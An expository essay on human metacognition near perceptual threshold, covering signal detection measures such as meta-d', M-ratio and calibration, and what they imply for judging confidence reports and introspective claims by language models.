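# Human self-judgement near the limits of perception and competence, and what it implies for AI self-reports

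## What is measured when people or machines judge themselves

Metacognition is the monitoring and evaluation of one's own thinking, as when a witness considers how sure she is that she recognises a face. Psychologists have long studied it by asking people how confident they are in an answer and then checking the answer. Henmon, an early experimenter, found that confidence and accuracy generally rise together but that confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, think later research largely supports this. A common claim is that people judge themselves worst at the limits of their ability, where a stimulus is barely visible or a question lies at the edge of what they know. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can state how sure they are of an answer and produce descriptions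 of their own internal states.

Whether the human pattern should carry over to AI systems depends on its cause. A self-judgement can be poor because the evidence behind it is weak, or because faulty self-monitoring makes poor use of the available evidence. More careful self-scrutiny would not help in the first case. Both failures can produce the same misplaced confidence, and telling them apart requires some measurement theory.

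### One trial and its machine counterpart

In an experiment, the psychologists Shekhar and Rahnev showed participants a faint striped patch, tilted left or right, for a tenth of a second against a noisy background. Participants used a single scale to report both the direction of the tilt and their confidence in it, from 50% (a guess between two options) to 100%. According to *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, they were right on 77.7% of trials on average, which is better than guessing but still includes regular mistakes.

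The answer about the tilt is a Type 1 judgement, a judgement about the world. The confidence rating is a Type 2 judgement, a judgement about one's own Type 1 judgement. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, treats the participant as an "actor" who chooses and a "rater" who assesses the choice, and works through one person's results at the highest of the three contrasts. With ratings above 72% counted as high confidence, the 998 trials divide as follows:

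| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the tilt | 415 | 440 | 855 |
| Wrong about the tilt | 5 | 138 | 143 |

The ratings carried real information. High-confidence answers were right 99% of the time, low-confidence answers 76% of the time.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, ran trials of the same form on the language models GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They took sentences containing the word "the", deleted one "the" from about half of them, and gave the model one sentence at a time, ten thousand in all. The model had to answer whether a "the" was missing (Type 1) and rate its confidence in that answer from 1 to 5 (Type 2).

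### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks, assumes that each stimulus produces an internal response, x, that varies from trial to trial. Low values of x favour "left" and high values favour "right". The values for left-tilted patches form a bell curve around one average, and those for right-tilted patches form a bell curve around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in units of the curves' spread, is called d' (d-prime) and measures how well the observer separates the two kinds of stimulus. She answers "right" whenever x exceeds a cut-off, the criterion c, which sets how much evidence she requires for that answer.

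Nobody can see x, but two proportions are enough to recover both quantities. The hit rate H is the share of right-tilted patches that the observer calls right-tilted, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of left-tilted patches that she calls right-tilted by mistake. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, then give:

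d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

An observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0. Suppose the experimenter starts fining her for false alarms, and she becomes so reluctant to answer "right" that her criterion moves to 1. Her hit rate falls to 50% and her false-alarm rate to about 2%. She now gets 74% of trials correct instead of 84%, but her d' is still 2 because she sees as well as before. A fainter patch would lower d' itself, and at a d' of 1 even the best criterion yields only 69% correct.

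Language models also shift their criteria. In all three tasks that Servajean and Servajean used, GPT-5 required more evidence before giving one of the two possible answers when the prompt warned that giving it carried a high risk. Its criterion was below −0.6 under one warning and above 0.6 under the opposite warning. A person or a model can therefore answer "yes" more often without being better at detection.

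### How much of the evidence reaches the confidence rating

The farther x lies from the criterion c, the more confident the observer can reasonably be, so she can rate her confidence by setting two further criteria, one on each side of c. Maniscalco and Lau work out the case where d' is 2, c is 0 and the confidence criteria are −1 and 1. The observer is then highly confident on 59% of her correct answers and 14% of her wrong ones. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. In Dayan's example, the corresponding figures are 49% and 3%. Both are lower partly because the way the ratings were split set a stricter standard for high confidence.

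Putting the 59% and the 14% into the formula for d' does not give a sound score for self-knowledge, as Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) explain in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*. The formula assumes bell curves, but the evidence on correct and wrong trials does not follow bell curves if the evidence for left and right tilts does. The observer with a d' of 2 would score about 1.1 by this method with her confidence criteria 0.5 units from the centre, 1.3 with them 1 unit away and 1.5 with them 2 units away, although her evidence was the same each time.

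Meta-d', which Maniscalco and Lau introduced, avoids the problem by working backwards from the confidence ratings. It is the d' at which an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind the choice when rating confidence, would produce the recorded ratings. Imagine a man who is right on 84% of trials, which gives him a d' of 2, but who is highly confident on 45% of his correct answers and 22% of his wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d' of 1 and confidence criteria at −1 and 1 would produce the same percentages, so his meta-d' is 1. The M-ratio, also called metacognitive efficiency, is meta-d' divided by d', which in his case is 0.5. It measures the share of the available evidence that is used in rating confidence. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is lost when confidence is rated.

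The division matters because metacognitive sensitivity rises and falls with task performance, even when self-monitoring stays the same. At the extreme, a person with a d' of zero is guessing, and she has no evidence that could distinguish her right guesses from her wrong ones.

Servajean and Servajean found a comparison in which the correction reversed the ranking. One popular measure of sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. DeepSeek scored higher on this measure when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral did when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. Mistral's d' was lower, and the popular measure partly reflected that difference. Across all models and tasks, M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

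The M-ratio can be unreliable near threshold, where this subject most needs it. There d' is small, and Fleming and Lau warn that dividing by a small number can give extreme values. An error of 0.1 in estimating meta-d' changes the M-ratio by 0.05 when d' is 2, but by 0.5 when d' is 0.2. A low M-ratio also doesn't identify its own cause. The observer may apply her confidence criteria inconsistently from trial to trial, or extra noise may enter the evidence she uses for the rating. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of human data and found faults in all of them. Many depended strongly on task performance.

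Meta-d' is further limited for language models because it needs a choice between two alternatives, and most questions people ask a chatbot are open-ended. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applied the two-choice formula to open-ended questions and got values close to 1 that the arithmetic alone guaranteed. The later version therefore replaced the M-ratio with another measure.

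### Calibration is a separate matter

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A person or model that reports 75% confidence over many trials is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*).

A subject can fail badly at this and still have perfect metacognitive sensitivity. Servajean and Servajean imagine someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one. Suppose she answers a hundred questions and gets 60 right. A listener who had worked out her habit could sort her answers without one mistake. But her average confidence is 99.6% against an accuracy of 60%, and not a single answer that she rates at 99% is correct. (No one could manage this using only the evidence behind the original choice, since evidence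 good enough to expose every error would have prevented the errors. She would have to learn something more after answering, as people sometimes do when they notice a slip.)

Confidence ratings can also be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Dayan mentions a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day and is perfectly calibrated but useless. The same is true of an observer who is right on 84% of trials and says "84%" each time. Dayan's real participant separated right from wrong quite well but was underconfident on the low-confidence trials, rating them all at 72% or less when 76% of the answers were right.

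A listener can correct for poor calibration by reinterpreting the rating, such as by reading the woman's "99%" as "wrong", but this doesn't help when the rating is the same for right and wrong answers.

### What "near the boundary" can mean

Discussions of self-knowledge at the limits often speak of cases near a boundary, and the phrase covers at least three situations.

The patch may be so faint that it shifts x only slightly compared with the random variation, so d' is low for the whole series of trials. Psychologists usually have this case in mind when they speak of a threshold, the stimulus strength at which performance reaches a set level. In *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits*, for example, participants said at which of two moments a patch had appeared, and the threshold was the contrast at which they were right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing (50%) and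 a perfect score.

Evidence may also fall close to the criterion on a single trial, even when the observer does well overall. An observer with a d' of 2, for example, will occasionally get an x of 0.1 from a patch, just on the "right" side of a criterion at 0. Her answer on that trial has about a 55% chance of being correct.

A judgement can also be hard because the thing being judged lies close to the border of a category. A line that leans half a degree clockwise is barely clockwise, even in good light. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features* describes two tasks that separate this kind of difficulty from faintness. In one, patches at full contrast leaned between 0.4 and 2.4 degrees away from a reference line, so they were easy to see but hard to classify. In the other, noisy low-contrast patches were hard to see but leaned between 7 and 42 degrees from vertical,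 well inside their category. *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* reports that the patches in Shekhar and Rahnev's experiment leaned 45 degrees, so only their low contrast, between 4.5% and 8%, made them difficult.

These situations often occur together, because a tiny tilt also produces a small difference in x and so a low d'. But they have different remedies, since more contrast strengthens a weak signal without tilting a line farther from vertical.

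Signal detection theory attributes poor self-judgement to weak signals and, on a single trial, to evidence close to the criterion. The edge of competence, the range of questions that a subject answers correctly only some of the time, resembles a weak signal, although experimenters cannot strengthen it as they can a faint image by raising the contrast. The philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument, by contrast, concerns the borders of categories. *Disjunctive Luminosity* (Johnson, 2021) summarises his example of a person who wakes freezing at dawn and warms up too gradually to notice any change from one moment to the next.

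### Two kinds of AI self-report

A language model can report on whether its answer is right ("I am 80% sure") or on an internal state ("I notice a thought about the sea"). The measures above apply directly to the first kind of report, because the researcher has an answer key. Researchers commonly either use the confidence a model states in words or infer its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Steyvers and Peters distinguish these two measures, which can disagree. Neither shows that the model inspects anything inside itself, because hard questions often look hard, and an outsider who saw only the questions might be less confident about the same ones. For this reason, Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether their models really monitor themselves.

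Reports on internal states usually can't be checked against a known correct answer. A model's training text is full of people describing their inner lives, so a model's fluent description of a mental state is weak evidence that it has that state.

Concept injection lets researchers check a model's report about its internal state against something they put there themselves. A language model processes text as lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Claude models as they received the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a pattern that represents the word's concept. He added the pattern to the model's activations at a chosen layer and strength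 while asking whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. On control trials he added nothing. Because the experimenter knows what was injected and when, he can count hits and false alarms as in any detection task. He can also vary the strength of the injection, much as a psychologist varies the contrast of an image, and Lindsey allows that some of the weak injections the model missed were "below threshold".

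Lindsey speaks of introspective awareness only when a model's report is correct and meets three further conditions. The report must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. And it must register the state as its own before putting it into words, a condition that Lindsey could test only indirectly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same criteria and changes the hidden activations while holding the visible text fixed.

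*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small models, injection raised the tendency to answer "yes" to a question about injected thoughts, but raised it just as much for an unrelated factual question whose correct answer was "no". The injection therefore loosened the models' criterion for answering "yes" without showing any sensitivity to the injected thoughts. Lindsey ran a similar check on the larger Claude Opus 4.1 and found no general shift towards "yes".

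Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added random patterns that disrupted the model's output as much as the real ones did, and a condition in which the model saw only its own altered words. Results with the method vary widely. In Lindsey's best case, the model correctly detected the injected pattern on about a fifth of trials, but it detected almost none of the pain states that Ferrara injected.

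### Four views

The weak-evidence view is that people judge themselves poorly near threshold because their confidence rests on the same noisy evidence as their answer, so even an ideal observer with an M-ratio of 1 would do no better. Others hold that human self-monitoring adds errors of its own. They expect M-ratios below 1, because noise can corrupt the confidence rating without affecting the choice, as in one of the models Rahnev tested.

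Williamson argues that knowledge requires a margin for error, so a person who only just feels cold may be unable to know that she does, however closely she attends to the feeling. In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan defends the margin-for-error premise against a long line of critics. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more basic doubt about machines in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They argue that present evidence does not establish that language models monitor their internal states at all, since the models' reports could come from cues in the input or from a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

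## The view that weak evidence explains poor self-judgement near threshold

On the weak-evidence view, people judge themselves poorly near threshold only because their confidence draws on the same faint evidence as their answers. This explanation does not depend on anything specific to brains. If it is correct, any system that detects faint signals and rates its own answers must also judge itself poorly near threshold, however well it monitors itself.

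### An ideal observer near threshold

The case for the view starts with an observer who monitors herself perfectly. She sees left-tilted and right-tilted patches equally often, and her internal response, x, to each kind follows a bell curve with a spread of 1. The two curves are centred equally far on either side of her criterion, 0. She reports high confidence whenever x is more than 1 from 0 in either direction.

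Suppose the patches are faint and d' is 0.5, so the curve for right-tilted patches centres on 0.25. A right-tilted patch then produces a response above 0 on 59.9% of trials, which is her accuracy, and above 1 on 22.7%. She is therefore highly confident on 38% of her correct answers (22.7/59.9). She is wrong on the other 40.1% of trials, and the response falls below −1 on 10.6% of all trials, so she is highly confident on 26% of her wrong answers (10.6/40.1). The same steps give the other rows of the table.

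| d' | Accuracy | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | Accuracy of high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 26% | 68% |
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% | 82% |
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% | 96% |

Her confidence separates right from wrong answers well at a d' of 2, poorly at 0.5 and not at all at 0. Yet she monitors herself equally well throughout. Her meta-d' always equals her d', so her M-ratio is 1 wherever it can be calculated. (At a d' of 0 it would mean dividing zero by zero.)

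Her errors become harder to distinguish from her correct answers as the signal weakens. At a d' of 2, the noise has to push a response a long way to produce an error, and most errors only just cross the midpoint. Their average distance from it is 0.53, compared with 1.29 for correct answers. At a d' of 0.5, the averages are 0.71 and 0.90, so distance from the midpoint is a much weaker guide to whether an answer is right.

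No cleverer use of x would help. For an observer who knows d', the chance of being right on a given trial is

1 / (1 + e^(−d' × |x|))

where |x| is the distance from the midpoint and e is about 2.718. This is the best estimate that the evidence allows. A response 1 unit from the midpoint gives an 88% chance of being right when d' is 2, but only 62% when d' is 0.5.

The formula also shows that weak evidence alone does not explain overconfidence. An observer who says "highly confident" at a distance of 1 in both cases will seem overconfident about the faint patches. She could avoid this by saying it only when her chance of being right is at least 88%. At a d' of 0.5, that requires a response at least 4 units from the midpoint, which happens about once in ten thousand trials. She would then be well calibrated but would almost never report high confidence. Weak evidence makes confidence uninformative,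 but overconfidence on hard questions needs a further cause, such as a failure to adjust one's standard.

The argument also assumes that the rating uses no evidence beyond x. A person who gets a second look at the patch, or notices how slowly she answered, has more evidence, and her meta-d' can then exceed her d'. Likewise, if a language model bases its confidence only on the evidence that produced its answer, that evidence limits how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This limit doesn't apply to a model that looks the answer up before rating it.

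### How human confidence changes with difficulty

People might still do worse than the ideal observer near threshold. If their self-monitoring broke down there, their M-ratio would fall as the stimuli became harder. Rahnev used three existing datasets to test how each of his 17 measures depends on difficulty. In one, 20 people completed 2,800 trials each at three levels of difficulty. In the other two, 466 and 484 people completed 210 trials each, and Rahnev divided the trials into an easier and a harder half.

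Five of the measures do not correct for task performance. Rahnev also divided each of these by the value that signal detection theory predicts for an observer with the same d' and criterion. The table gives the change from the hardest to the easiest stimuli as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Statisticians usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Measure of how well confidence follows accuracy | Change as the task gets easier | Change after dividing by the predicted value |
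|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | −0.18 (M-ratio) |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 2.29 | −0.39 |
| Rank correlation of confidence and accuracy | 2.95 | −0.11 |
| Ordinary correlation of confidence and accuracy | 1.34 | −0.17 |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 1.81 | −0.23 |

All five unadjusted measures rise steeply as the task gets easier, as they do for the ideal observer. The rise disappears after the division, and the M-ratio barely changes with difficulty. If anything, it is slightly higher on harder stimuli.

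A measure could also stay level because it is too crude to detect a change. To check this, Rahnev altered the confidence ratings in a small share of trials, lowering them by one point if the answer was correct and raising them by one point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, average meta-d' dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%. The M-ratio fell too, so it does respond when confidence ratings become less informative about accuracy.

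Rahnev also considers a measure better if it does not vary with difficulty, since he sees little reason why the contrast of an image should affect a person's metacognitive ability. Someone who suspects that this ability does decline near threshold could object that a measure which stays level hides the decline. But dividing by the predicted value did not guarantee a level result. When Rahnev subtracted the predicted value instead, people fell further short of the prediction on easy stimuli than on hard ones, which does not support the suspicion.

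One of the 17 measures, an estimate of how much noise enters the confidence rating after the choice, does hint at a decline. It was slightly lower on easier stimuli (−0.29), so ratings were somewhat noisier on harder ones. The evidence is also most limited near threshold. The M-ratio is unstable at low d', so Rahnev recommends using it at a d' above 1. He also limits his reasoning to changes in the stimulus. Making a task harder by adding a second, simultaneous task might also burden self-monitoring.

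With those limits, metacognitive sensitivity is lowest when people perform at chance, but metacognitive efficiency does not noticeably drop as stimuli approach threshold. This supports the weak-evidence view of why self-judgement gets worse with difficulty. It doesn't show that weak evidence is the only source of error, because an M-ratio can stay constant at a value below 1. That loss would come from self-monitoring and affect easy and hard stimuli alike.

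### Answering correctly without knowing it

Some psychologists believe that self-judgement can fail more drastically near threshold, with people perceiving a stimulus well enough to answer correctly but having no idea that they perceive it. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on unconscious perception, describes an 1884 experiment in which Peirce and Jastrow had participants compare pressures on a finger and rate their awareness of any difference. Participants did better than chance even when they reported no awareness. If this is common, the weak-evidence view is wrong, because evidence good enough to guide people's answers would not be informing their confidence ratings.

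However, a report of having seen nothing is hard to interpret. The person may have had no awareness of the stimulus, or she may have had a faint impression that fell short of her criterion for saying "seen". Michel, in *Confidence in consciousness research*, imagines an experimenter who pays him $100 every time he answers "guess". He would answer "guess" on every trial but see as well as before. Michel concludes that only a pattern over many trials, not a single report of low confidence, can reveal unconscious perception.

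People do sometimes report cautiously. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual on a trial in which an unexpected extra line sometimes appeared. The group had a d' of 1.81 and a criterion of 0.31, so they needed more evidence to say "yes" than unbiased observers would. These values imply that they missed the line about 28% of the time, compared with about 18% for an unbiased group with the same d'. As a group, those who said they had noticed nothing still did better than chance on forced-choice questions about the line.

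Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes even for visually masked stimuli*, avoided the effect of the criterion by having people compare two of their own answers. Each trial had two intervals. In one, a striped patch tilted left or right appeared for 33 to 40 milliseconds between bursts of visual noise, called masks, which made it hard to see. In the other, the masks appeared without a patch. Nine observers stated a direction of tilt for both intervals, though they could only guess when there was no patch, and bet on the answer they trusted more. If they had perceived the tilt without any self-knowledge, they would have answered better than chance about the patch but bet equally often on each interval.

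Peters and Lau found no such pattern. As soon as observers could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the interval with the patch more often than chance. Their bets did lag behind their answers. At 75% accuracy about the tilt, they bet on the patch 68.6% of the time, averaged over twelve sets of data. (Three of the nine observers returned for a second experiment, in which they knew that one interval was empty and received feedback on their bets. The results were much the same.)

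Peters and Lau built an ideal observer for the task and it lagged too, so the lag doesn't by itself show imperfect self-knowledge. Judging the tilt involves the noise in one interval, but choosing between bets involves the noise in both. Sometimes the noise in the empty interval resembles a tilted patch more than the real patch does. An observer who weighs the evidence perfectly will then bet on the empty interval, even if her answer about the real patch was correct.

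To see whether people fell below this ideal, Peters and Lau added noise to the model's bets but not to its answers about the tilt. The ideal version accounted for 56.5% of the variation in people's responses on average, only slightly more than the 56.3% for the version with the least added noise. Versions with more noise accounted for 55.5% and 53.9%. For three of the twelve data sets, a little noise improved the fit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a wide range of stimuli that people perceive without knowing it, but only weak evidence against a small loss of information. Balsdon and Clifford reach a compatible result in *Visual processing* (2018). They found the usual gap between the threshold for discriminating a stimulus and the threshold for being aware of it, which they could explain with a model in which both judgements used the same evidence.

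Critics of the betting method point out that an observer might bet on the right interval because she saw something there, without any awareness of its tilt. Jimenez and colleagues use the term "criterion content fallacy" for the mistake of treating awareness of any part of a stimulus as awareness of the relevant feature. Peters and Lau had anticipated part of this objection. An observer who bet on whichever interval had something in it would do so even when she got the tilt wrong. But when their observers got the tilt wrong, they bet on the patch only about half the time, including at high contrast. This is a good reason to think the bets reflected confidence in the answers, although it doesn't establish what observers were aware of when the patch was barely visible.

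Later researchers addressed the criticism by showing a stimulus in both intervals but including the relevant feature in only one. Their results conflict. Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) report in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* that Rajananda and colleagues found no unconscious perception of emotion in faces, whereas Elosegi and colleagues found that people could unconsciously perceive whether a stream of images showed mostly living or non-living things.

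Amerio and colleagues, who include Peters, used a simpler stimulus. They showed twelve people two short vertical lines, one above the other, in each of two intervals. In one interval the upper line was slightly to the left or right of the lower one, and in the other the lines were aligned. Participants reported the direction of the shift in both intervals and then chose the interval in which it was more visible. In some blocks the lines appeared for only one to three thousandths of a second, and in others a mask followed them.

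At the shortest flash, participants got the direction right on 55% of trials but picked the correct interval as the more visible one on only 47%. Stricter checks did not support this apparent perception without awareness. With a slightly longer flash, participants still chose the interval no better than chance, but they got the direction right on 62% of trials when they had chosen the correct interval and 53% when they had not. The two percentages should have been equal if the choice of interval carried no information about the shift. The method also had some bias, since participants favoured the first interval at the shortest flash, choosing it 58% of the time when it contained the shift and 64% when it did not.

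Amerio and colleagues also fitted seven models of an observer, each with and without extra noise in the visibility judgement. The noisy versions predicted new data slightly better, though a statistical test that penalises added complexity favoured the noiseless version of five models. The best fit required much more noise for the hardest stimuli than for the easiest. They conclude that people have slightly less than ideal access to their own sensory evidence, and that this shortfall is not a side effect of the task. Noise also increased slightly on harder stimuli in Rahnev's data. Weak evidence may therefore explain most, but not all, of the decline in self-judgement near threshold.

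Jimenez and colleagues regard the wider dispute as open. They cite evidence that the threshold for reporting awareness can be higher than, lower than or the same as the threshold for discrimination, depending on the methods used. Peters and Lau mention a report, not about perception, in which people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, even though their answers were no better than chance. If the result is sound, those participants must have drawn on information beyond the evidence behind their answers.

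### Weak experiences

In these experiments, people rate their confidence in an answer about the outside world. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales extends the reasoning to judgements about one's own experiences, such as whether one is in pain. He defines introspection as directing attention to one's current conscious experiences to make judgements about them. In perception, a stronger stimulus usually produces a stronger internal response, and so a more accurate judgement. Morales argues that in introspection the experience takes the place of the stimulus, so a more intense experience usually produces a stronger introspective response, although noise can weaken or strengthen that response on any occasion.

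Morales's main example is toothache. A woman with a severe toothache judges correctly and confidently that she is in pain. After taking painkillers she has only a mild pain, and when she attends to it she sincerely judges that it has gone. In another version the pain is equally mild, but she knows from experience that painkillers take hours to work fully, so she needs less evidence to conclude that she is in pain, and she is right. Morales also describes a frightened patient who yelps at the sound of the drill although the anaesthetic has left him unable to feel pain. Fear may have strengthened his introspective response or lowered his criterion for judging that he was in pain.

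Morales gives no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the account. The introspective response averages 0 without pain, 1.5 with mild pain and 4 with severe pain, with a spread of 1 in each case. If a person reports pain whenever the response exceeds 1.5, she will detect severe pain 99% of the time and mild pain 50% of the time, and will mistakenly report pain 7% of the time when she has none. If experience with painkillers lowers her criterion to 1, she will detect mild pain 69% of the time, but her false alarm rate will rise to 16%. Her ability to distinguish mild pain from no pain is the same in both cases.

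This account is attractive partly because it explains a long disagreement about introspection. Descartes held that he could not be wrong about seeming to feel heat, even in a dream. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that people make large and lasting mistakes about their current experience, and that defenders of introspection choose easy examples such as vivid pain. On Morales's account, introspection is reliable for intense experiences but not for faint ones, so each side is generalising from the cases that support it.

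The account treats introspection as a kind of inner sense, a comparison many philosophers reject. Christopher Hill objected that looking at a thing leaves it unchanged, whereas examining a sensation can alter it. Morales accepts that attention may make a pain more intense. He replies that introspection resembles perception in how the mind processes a signal, not in having an organ like the eye. Attention to an object also changes how the visual system represents it. This reply answers Hill's objection as stated, but Morales acknowledges that if attending to a faint pain makes it stronger, nobody can introspect what the pain was like unattended.

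Sydney Shoemaker raised a deeper objection. If introspection were like perception, a person could be in a mental state and have no introspective access to it, just as a blind person has no visual access to a table. Shoemaker considered this nonsense because it would allow someone to be in extreme pain and not know it. He argued that a rational person in a mental state will, under suitable background conditions, believe that she is in it. Morales replies that this may be nearly true of extreme pain but false of very weak pain. He adds that self-evaluation can fail while perception remains intact. In one study, patients with damage to the front of the brain performed normally on a visual task, but their metacognitive efficiency was half the usual level.

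The brain-damage evidence concerns confidence in answers, but Morales needs it to apply to experiences too. He grants that the two differ in principle but says they differ little in practice, because Peters and Lau got almost the same results whether they asked people which patch was more visible or asked them to bet. That supports the link for faint images. It helps less with pain, where an experimenter has no correct answers to check reports against, and Morales himself observes that other people can rarely correct an introspective mistake. His theory predicts that introspective d' is lower for mild pains than for severe ones, but nobody can yet measure that d' the way psychologists measure it for tilted patches.

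Weak evidence about the world also need not mean a weak experience. People see little detail or colour at the edge of the visual field, yet the view there seldom seems lacking to them, and they tend to be overconfident about what they can distinguish. Morales interprets this as a strong experience built on a weak perceptual response. If that is right, someone could describe her experience accurately and still be wrong about what is in front of her. The intensity of an experience may also be a poor guide to accuracy, since people are more confident about stimuli that look stronger even when their answers are no better.

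Dołęga, in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, finds the comparison between introspection and perception loose and questions how direct introspection is supposed to be. The introspective response seems to give direct access to an experience, but setting a criterion looks more like inference. Dołęga also notes that Morales does not explain how people choose their confidence criteria. Morales places these criteria closer to the detection criterion than he does for perception, to capture the common intuition that introspection is rarely badly wrong.

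The placement strongly affects how confident people are when they are wrong about weak experiences. In the invented example, the woman with the criterion of 1.5 misses half of her mild pains. If she is highly confident whenever her response is more than 0.25 from the criterion, she will be highly confident that she has no pain in 80% of those misses. If she requires a distance of 1, the figure falls to 32%. Morales's theory allows either placement, so it predicts that people will often be wrong about weak experiences, but not whether they will doubt themselves when they are.

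## The view that human self-monitoring adds errors of its own

Weak evidence explains why people judge themselves less accurately as a stimulus fades, but people can also make errors when they turn that evidence into confidence. Researchers have described three such errors: people apply their confidence criteria inconsistently, they neglect evidence against the answer they chose, and they judge themselves less accurately when they report that a stimulus was absent. If these errors come from human mechanisms, an AI system would make them only if it shared those mechanisms.

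### Noise that affects confidence but not the choice

Suppose the ideal observer with a d' of 2 cannot hold her confidence criteria at −1 and 1. They are at −0.5 and 0.5 on half the trials and at −1.5 and 1.5 on the other half. Her choices stay the same, and she is still highly confident on 59% of her correct answers, but she is now highly confident on 23% of her wrong answers, up from 14%. Her meta-d' falls to about 1.55 and her M-ratio to just under 0.8. Psychologists call this kind of disturbance metacognitive noise.

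*How Do Humans Give Confidence?* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2023) looked for it by fitting 14 models of confidence to data from three experiments. In the first, 59 people saw a grid of 49 letters for half a second, said whether it held more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They each did this about 3,350 times and were right 75% of the time. The second was the tilted-patch experiment, with 20 people. In the third, 45 people judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, at eight levels of difficulty, and their accuracy fell from 99% at the easiest level to 57% at the hardest. Each model predicts how often a person will give each combination of answer and rating. Shekhar and Rahnev scored the models on how well those predictions matched the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

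In the first two experiments, the best model added lognormal noise to the confidence criteria. On each trial, the distance of a confidence criterion from the decision criterion is

e^(m + s × n)

where m sets the typical distance, s the amount of noise, and n is a fresh random draw from a standard bell curve. The noise multiplies the distance, so criteria for high confidence vary more than criteria for low confidence. If s is 0.5, a criterion that typically lies 0.5 from the decision criterion will fall between 0.3 and 0.8 on about two thirds of trials, and one that typically lies 2 away will fall between 1.2 and 3.3.

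Adding the extra noise to signal detection theory significantly improved the fit for 34 of the 59 people in the first experiment, 11 of 20 in the second and 22 of 45 in the third, an average of 54%. The theory was enough without it for the rest.

A different model best fitted the data from the moving dots. In this model, confidence does not depend on evidence against the chosen answer. People in that experiment grew more confident in their wrong answers as the motion became clearer, whereas an ideal observer would have grown less confident. Shekhar and Rahnev then built a model that combines lognormal noise with a tendency to feel more confident whenever the stimulus is easy to see. It fitted both experiments with several difficulty levels better than any of the original 14 models.

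They suspect that people cannot hold their criteria steady from trial to trial, or that information the experimenter does not track influences their ratings. Neither explanation requires a separate self-monitoring system. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked whether the noise has anything to do with self-monitoring at all. To make an ordinary choice, a person only has to say which way the evidence points, but to rate her confidence she has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a given rating. Confidence ratings might therefore be noisier simply because they require finer grading.

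To test this, Zheng and colleagues showed 319 people two squares and asked which had more dots (100 against 85). In one condition, participants also said whether they were more or less than 75% sure. In others, they gave no confidence rating but saw a cue, such as a message that the left square was three times more likely to be correct or that a correct "left" would earn three points instead of one. Someone who uses such a cue ideally will answer "right" only if the dots alone make her at least 75% sure, which is also the standard for a high-confidence "right". The estimated noise did not differ significantly between any two conditions.

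This result is evidence against a special fault in self-monitoring, but similar amounts of noise could still have different sources, and each person completed only 100 to 150 trials per condition. Zheng and colleagues list possible sources, including carry-over from earlier trials, changes in arousal and random drift in the criterion. A language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation has no arousal and nothing to carry over. It may still give the same answer different confidence ratings, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. So an AI system's confidence could be noisy without the human causes, and the M-ratios below 1 that Servajean and Servajean found in language models do not show that the causes are the same.

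### When the evidence does not follow a bell curve

An M-ratio below 1 may not even indicate noise. Meta-d' assumes that the internal responses to each stimulus follow a bell curve, but Arnold, Johnston and colleagues argue in *On why we lack confidence in some signal-detection-based analyses of confidence* (2023) that they often do not. For example, people tend to misperceive nearly vertical lines in one direction more than the other, which would skew the distribution. Even a small departure from the bell curve can distort meta-d', because high-confidence answers come from the tails, where such departures matter most.

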